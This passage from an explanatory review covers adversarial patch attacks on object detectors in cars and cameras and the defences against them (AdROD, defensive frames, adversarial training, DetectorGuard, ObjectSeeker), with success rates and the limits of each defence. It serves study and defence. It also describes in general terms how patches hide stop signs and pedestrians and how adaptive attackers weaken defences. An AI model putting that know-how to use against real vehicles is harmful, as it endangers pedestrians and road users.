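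The estimates depend heavily on how quickly a car stores a sign in memory. Wang and colleagues knew only that one second was enough, so they averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. For SIB at 48 km/h, their formula gives a success rate of about 70% if the car needs one second, but about 0.1% if it needs 0.05 seconds.

Memory cannot explain all of the failed attacks. The one car without sign memory still recognised the stop sign with all six patches, and both successful attacks were against a car that had sign memory. The detectors in these cars may have responded differently to the patches than the models used to design them.

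The low speed may also have helped the cars. A sign detectable from 30 metres stays in view for about 13 seconds at 8 km/h, but only about 2 seconds at 48 km/h. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands.

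### What a test of a closed system can establish

A successful attack on a commercial car proves that this car model can fail under the tested conditions. If the attack fails, the car might still fail against a stronger patch or when approaching faster. Testers also can't tell from a missing dashboard symbol whether the car would have braked.

Tests without an attacker have the same limits. *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* (Zino) reports on tests of automatic pedestrian braking in three 2023 models by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Each car drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) toward a dummy crossing the road in the dark or under street lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow down when the dummy wore reflective strips.

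The Forester's result shows that a car could detect the dummy and stop in time under nearly all of these conditions. It does not show whether the other two cars failed because of a low confidence score or a later step. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that pedestrian crash prevention systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make almost no difference on dark roads. These results are for the whole system, so attributing a failure to the confidence score would require the car's internal records of boxes, scores, tracks and braking commands.

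## Tests of ways to recognise and withstand an attack

Investigators can study a car's internal records after a crash, but the car has to react while it is driving. The detector's list looks the same whether a box disappeared because the object left or because the detector missed it, and an attack makes a miss more likely.

### The chance of a person where there is no box

Suppose a person stands in a certain part of the picture in 10% of images. The detector returns no box there in 5% of the images with a person and in 98% of the images without one. Out of 1,000 images, 100 have a person there, and the detector returns no box in 5 of them. The other 900 have no person there, and the detector returns no box in 882 of them. A person is therefore present in 5 of the 887 images without a box, or about 0.6%.

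Now suppose an attack raises the miss rate from 5% to 80%. A person is then present in 80 of 962 images without a box, or about 8%. That is almost the 10% that anyone could have assumed without running the detector. In general,

P(person | no box) = πm / (πm + (1 − π)q),

where π is how often a person is there, m is the miss rate, and q is the share of empty places without a box. The attack changes only m, which does not appear in the detector's output. A user who measured m on ordinary images will still assume 0.6%, which is too low by a factor of about 15.

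Rare attacks hardly affect a detector's average error rates. If one person in 100 wears a pattern that hides them 80% of the time, the overall miss rate rises from 5% to 5.75%, and the chance that a person is present where the detector draws no box rises from 0.56% to 0.65%. But an intruder chooses when to wear the pattern, so these averages are a poor guide to how reliable the detector will be during a break-in.

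### Sudden losses and real departures

If the detector found the person in the previous frame, 10% is the wrong starting probability. At 30 frames per second, someone in the middle of the picture cannot walk out of it between two frames, though they may step behind a parked van. The table gives the chance that the person is still in view, assuming that someone is hidden this way once in 1,000 frames and that misses in successive frames are independent.

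| What the system has received | Miss rate 5% | Miss rate 80% (attack) |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier detection, one frame without a box | 0.6% | 8% |
| Detection in the previous frame, then one frame without a box | 98% | 99.9% |
| Detection, then three frames without a box | 11% | 99.5% |

A single frame without a detection, after a good one, is almost certainly a miss, with or without an attack. After three such frames in a row, the person has probably left if the detector is working normally, but is almost certainly still there if it is under attack. Real misses tend to come in runs, so the 11% is too low. Even so, the longer the gap lasts, the more its interpretation depends on an unknown miss rate.

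A sharp fall in confidence scores is a good reason to suspect an attack, but the scores alone are not enough to identify the cause. The system needs other evidence, such as how the object disappeared or a measurement that does not depend on the same image.

### When a missing box leaves a trace

Two of the studies appear to contradict each other on whether a system can notice a missed object. Liang and colleagues, who tested patches on eleven models, write that of their three types of failure, only a missing box is "visible to a downstream system". Taylor and colleagues, who studied detection in bad weather, write that "a miss leaves no trace at run time".

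Both can be right. Every image in Liang and colleagues' test showed a person, so a detector that found nothing had clearly failed. On the roads that Taylor and colleagues consider, it is normal for a detector to find nothing.

A system can notice that an object's box is missing only if something other than the current boxes leads it to expect the object, such as a track from earlier frames, a stop sign on a map or a radar echo. In the table, a missing box is highly suspicious right after a detection but unremarkable if there was no earlier one. An object hidden from the moment it comes into view has no track, so the system can't notice the miss unless another source reports the object. The system can also detect a misplaced box if it is far from the position the tracker predicted.

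A second sensor can supply this expectation even without a track. Suppose a radar reports an obstacle 90% of the time when a person is present and 5% of the time when no one is, and its errors are independent of the camera's. If the radar reports an obstacle where the detector has no box, the chance that a person is there is about 9% at the normal miss rate and 62% under attack. The benefit depends on the errors being independent, and darkness or heavy rain could affect both sensors. The defences in the rest of this section use only the camera.

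### Why guarantees lapse under attack

If a detector is calibrated on ordinary images, 10% of its boxes with a score of 0.1 are correct. An attacker can lower pedestrians' scores from 0.9 to 0.1. In images attacked this way, far more than 10% of the boxes at 0.1 are correct. Recalibrating on these images would correct the scores for this attack, but would give ordinary background boxes that now score 0.1 much too high a score.

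Conformal risk control assumes that the new image is exchangeable with the labelled ones, and an attacker who designs an image for the detector also breaks this assumption. Taylor and colleagues cite a version that allows for arbitrary changes. It adds a penalty to the limit, equal to the largest possible loss times the sum of the total variation distances between the labelled images and the new one. The total variation distance is 0 if two sources produce the same images with the same probabilities, and 1 if they have no images in common.

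The largest possible loss is 1, which means the detector missed every object. If every attacked image contains a pattern that no labelled image has, the distance is also 1. A guaranteed limit of 20% then rises above 100%, so even a detector that misses every object would meet it.

Adding attacked images to the labelled set does not solve the problem. If they make up 1% of the images, the detector can miss every object in them and use only one of the 20 percentage points allowed for misses. A separate threshold for attacked images, like the separate thresholds for fog, would cover only patterns similar to those already collected. Unlike fog, an attacker can respond to the new threshold with a new pattern.

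### Testing whether an answer survives small changes

Another idea is to alter the image slightly and see whether the result changes. Kalita and Singh (2026) tested this on image classifiers, which give a whole image one label, in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* They applied six mild changes: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score gives equal weight to the share of changes that leave the label the same and to how little the confidence varies.

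They then attacked the classifiers by changing each colour value by at most 2 of 255 steps. In random pairs of one attacked and one clean image, the attacked image had the lower consistency score 83% of the time, but the lower confidence only 37% of the time. Picking the less confident image as the attacked one was therefore worse than guessing. These attacks usually made the classifier more confident in a wrong label.

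On clean images, the consistency check was worse than confidence at finding ordinary errors and took 8 to 15 times as much computation. An attacker who took the check into account could still evade it, but succeeded much less often. The results might differ for an object detector, because an attack that hides objects lowers scores instead of raising them.

Kalita and Singh also derived a guarantee that a label will not change. A classifier's margin is the gap between its highest logit and the next. The label can change only if the fall in the highest logit and the rise in another add up to at least the margin. With a margin of 2, a fall of 0.8 and a rise of 0.7 total only 1.5, so the label stays the same. They measured how far the six changes moved the logits on a set of unlabelled images and certified a new image only if its margin exceeded nearly all of these movements. The user chooses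 the maximum chance that an image is certified and its label changes anyway, and this limit held in all 84 runs.

This guarantee also requires exchangeable images and covers only the six mild changes. An attacked image may have a large margin in favour of the wrong label, and the certificate would then show only that the wrong label is stable.

### Objects that vanish too abruptly

Wu and colleagues built a check over time into AdROD, the defence they tested on patched stop signs. Its on-demand version, AdROD-II, relies on the fact that objects usually disappear gradually. A car that drives away gets smaller, and a person who walks behind a wall is first partly hidden. The check has four steps:

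1. A tracker records each object's position and size, and how quickly they change.
2. If an object disappears without the expected shrinking, the tracker puts it on a watch list and keeps predicting its position.
3. If the detector finds the object again within three frames, the system treats the gap as an ordinary miss.
4. Otherwise, up to ten additional detectors process the image one after another until one finds the object near its predicted position.

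In one outdoor recording, the main detector stopped detecting a patched stop sign at frame 126, and the additional detectors started at frame 128. Over the whole approach to the sign, the attack still succeeded in 5.8% of frames. Waiting one frame instead of three before starting the additional detectors lowered this to 3.3%, but they then started at almost every brief miss. Waiting five frames raised it to 7.9%.

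AdROD-II adds only 3% to the detector's run time while nothing is wrong. Under attack, it takes about five times as long as the undefended detector and processes 13.9 frames per second on a small onboard computer. Brief misses and brief false alarms can also activate the defence. Wu and colleagues do not report how often this happens in ordinary traffic.

If the additional detectors find nothing for some time, the system issues a warning and switches them off. The warning can mean either that the attack succeeded or that there was no object to recover. AdROD-II also needs at least one earlier detection, so the check never starts if the patch works from the moment the sign comes into view. Wu and colleagues suggest running the additional detectors at regular intervals as a fallback.

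### A frame around the picture

Some defences try to restore the score instead of looking for a sudden fall. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame*, surround every image with the same patterned border and leave the detector unchanged. A border can affect a person in the middle of the picture for the same reason that a patch can suppress objects it does not touch.

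Yu and colleagues designed the border by alternating between adjusting an adversarial patch to lower the objectness scores and adjusting the border to bring the detector's output back to what it was for the clean image. Their maps of YOLOv2's objectness scores for several pictures show high scores around people in the clean images. The scores fade when the patches are added and return when the border is added as well.

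| INRIA pedestrian photographs | YOLOv2 without frame | YOLOv2 with frame | Faster R-CNN without frame | Faster R-CNN with frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP, no attack | 89.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| AP, patch by Thys and colleagues | 18.8 | 52.0 | 49.2 | 69.3 |
| Time per image, milliseconds | 23.1 | 28.3 | 70.0 | 83.1 |

The frame recovered a little less than half of the average precision that YOLOv2 had lost and about half of what Faster R-CNN had lost. On clean images, it lowered average precision by less than one point for these two detectors, but by 1.6 to 2.6 points for four specialised pedestrian detectors.

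Yu and colleagues do not report false alarms at a fixed threshold. They argue that finding people again matters more than avoiding false alarms. The small loss of AP on clean images shows that the frame did not greatly change how the boxes ranked by score, but a frame designed to raise objectness could still push more background boxes above a given threshold. On current YOLO versions, which lack an objectness output, a frame would have to raise the class scores instead.

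### Detectors that change with every frame

An attacker usually designs a patch for one detector. AdROD makes this harder by generating new detectors from random numbers for every frame. It uses a HyperNetwork, a network that produces settings for another network, to make small changes to an existing detector. Each new detector receives its own version of the image, with the pixels rearranged within 4-by-4 blocks. Wu and colleagues trained the system on clean images only.

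In a test of the two kinds of variation, a patch on stop signs hid the sign from the undefended detector in 72.8% of images. Varying only the settings reduced the rate to 61.3%, rearranging only the pixels reduced it to 49.8%, and doing both reduced it to 19.5%. However, keeping every box that any of the ten detectors returned lowered mAP on clean images from 56.2 to 42.4.

Lowering the confidence threshold to recover hidden objects also lets in false alarms, because both have low scores. Wu and colleagues found that the detectors disagreed more about hidden objects, because the patch misled some of them and not others. AdROD-I, the version that runs all the time, keeps boxes that score at least 0.5. Between 0.3 and 0.5, it therefore keeps only boxes at the ten positions where the objectness scores vary most. It then adds the original detector's boxes.

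This raised mAP on clean images to 54.1 without weakening the defence. Precision was 64.6%, compared with 66.6% for the undefended detector, so a slightly larger share of the boxes were false alarms. The larger drawback is speed. AdROD-I takes about 13 times as long as a single detector and runs at 5.4 frames per second on the onboard computer, so a car at 40 km/h travels about 2 metres between frames.

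The attack with the printed patch succeeded in 2.5% of frames outdoors. In the simulated approach to a stop sign, AdROD-I missed no stops at speeds up to 40 km/h, while AdROD-II missed a few at 40 km/h.

A third party then recorded two patches from a moving vehicle with a different camera, and the results were worse. The patches succeeded in 75.9% and 71.9% of frames without a defence, in 31.0% and 21.9% with AdROD-I, and in about 34% with AdROD-II. These percentages are consistent with samples of 29 and 32 frames, so the differences between AdROD-I and AdROD-II could be due to chance.

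### Training on attacks and removing patches

Adversarial training adds attacked images with correct boxes to the training set, so the detector learns to find the object despite the attack pattern. The retraining on artificial emergency lights in *PaniCar* used the same approach. Adversarial training doesn't increase the detector's run time, but the detector mainly learns to resist the attacks it was trained on.

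Wu and colleagues compared it with AdROD-I and with two methods that alter the image first. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) weakens areas of strong contrast, and Segment-and-Complete (SAC) tries to find and remove a patch. The last three columns show how often each attack succeeded.

| Defence | mAP on clean images | Precision on clean images | Run time | Patch on stop sign | Square patch on person | Fixed patch on car |
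|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 66.6% | 1 | 72.8% | 58.7% | 91.3% |
| LGS | 47.2 | 61.3% | 1.1 | 52.1% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| SAC | 55.8 | 66.7% | 5.6 | 72.8% | 12.4% | 64.4% |
| Training on patched stop signs | 53.9 | 63.4% | 1 | 19.0% | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| AdROD-I | 54.1 | 64.6% | 13.1 | 19.5% | 8.8% | 24.7% |

The detector trained on patched stop signs was about as good as AdROD-I on stop signs, but it missed more people with the square patch than the detector without that training did. SAC did well against the square patch, but when the patch on the person was a rectangle, the attack succeeded in 63.5% of images with SAC and 68.5% without it. A defence tested on only one object or patch shape can therefore look much stronger than it is.

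Combining defences can also improve protection. Yu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on patched images and then attacked it with newly designed patches. Its average precision (AP) was 54.2 without the defensive frame and 63.5 with it.

### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks in the table were designed for the undefended detector. A fairer test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the pattern to defeat both the defence and the detector. Yu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact frame. Wu and colleagues gave the attacker AdROD's generator but not the random numbers it would use at run time.

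| Defence and measure | No defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame on YOLOv2, AP (higher is better) | 18.8 | 52.0 | 44.5 |
| Frame on Faster R-CNN, AP (higher is better) | 49.2 | 69.3 | 59.4 |
| AdROD-I, attack success (lower is better) | 72.8% | 19.5% | 25.7% |

Both defences became weaker but still helped. The 25.7% success rate is the highest Wu and colleagues found. When they designed the patch against ten generated detectors instead of two, the rate fell to 15.3%. But this patch hid the sign from the undefended detector in only 22.2% of images, so the lower rate may reflect a failed search for a good patch rather than the strength of AdROD.

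Wu and colleagues also designed patches to make the detectors' outputs agree, so that AdROD-I would not detect the hidden object. These patches were less successful than the ordinary adaptive ones. The adaptive tests did not cover AdROD-II's check for abrupt disappearances. Kalita and Singh point out that detection methods that seemed effective against fixed attacks have often failed once attackers knew about them. An adaptive test shows only that the attacks tried so far failed, and a better attack may still succeed.

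### What a certified defence proves

A certified defence has a proof that covers every attack of a stated kind, including those by someone who knows the defence in full. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) presented the first certified defence against patches that hide objects. For each object that passes the paper's analysis, the system will either detect at least part of it or raise an alert, whatever the attacker puts on the patch. The proof covers a single patch of limited size.

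DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates whether each part of the image contains an object. If the second network finds an object that none of the detector's boxes account for, the system raises an alert. The alert provides the trace that Taylor and colleagues describe as missing, and the system doesn't need earlier frames to produce it.

The second network resists patches because each of its features depends on only a small area of the image. If a patch is p pixels wide, each feature covers r pixels, and neighbouring features are s pixels apart, the patch can affect at most

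⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. Take an image of 416 by 416 pixels with features 8 pixels apart, or 2,704 in all. A patch 32 pixels wide can affect up to 64 of them if each covers 33 pixels, but up to 841 if each covers 200. The network then combines the features in a way that limits the influence of the affected ones, for example by majority vote.

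Networks like the second one in DetectorGuard miss many objects on clean images. DetectorGuard tolerates this because it keeps the ordinary detector's box when the second network finds nothing there. Xiang and Mittal report a loss of less than 1% on clean images. False alerts still matter, because a program that raised an alert on every image would also satisfy the guarantee. Xiang and Mittal tuned the second network so that most of its errors are misses, which do not cause alerts.

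DetectorGuard raises an alert but does not restore the missing box. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) report in *ObjectSeeker* that it certifies only about 30% of objects on PASCAL VOC and 10% on COCO, even when the patch covers 1% of the image and is far from the object. Their own defence certifies two to six times as many objects and returns a box instead of an alert.

ObjectSeeker divides the image with a set of vertical and horizontal lines. For each line, it runs an ordinary detector twice, once with each side covered. If the line does not cross the patch, one of the two runs excludes the patch, whatever its shape or position. The detector can find the object only if it is still recognisable in the uncovered part. ObjectSeeker then adds any boxes from these runs that the original detector's boxes do not already account for.

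For a certified object, the proof guarantees a box of the right class that covers more than a chosen share of the object. This is weaker than the usual requirement of an IoU of 0.50. For example, a box around the upper 30% of a pedestrian could satisfy the guarantee but would normally count as a miss.

Xiang and colleagues report a loss of about 1% on clean images. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, precision was 66.2% with ObjectSeeker and 66.6% without it, so ObjectSeeker caused hardly any more false alarms. But each line requires two more runs of the detector, so ten vertical and ten horizontal lines add 40 runs. With the original settings, ObjectSeeker took 96.6 times as long as the undefended detector, which is far too slow for a moving car.

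ObjectSeeker also did little against some patches placed on the object. The attack on cars succeeded in 91.3% of images with or without ObjectSeeker, while the success rate of the attack on stop signs fell from 72.8% to 65.1% with it. These results are consistent with the proof, which covers only certified objects and allows loosely fitting boxes that Wu and colleagues may have counted as failures.

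Certification also requires the object's true box and the size of the patch. Researchers can therefore measure what share of objects is certified in labelled images, but the check cannot be run on a pedestrian in front of a car, because no true box is available there. An attacker who knows the system can choose an object that is not certified. A proof for one small patch may also not cover printed clothing over most of the body or glare across much of the picture.
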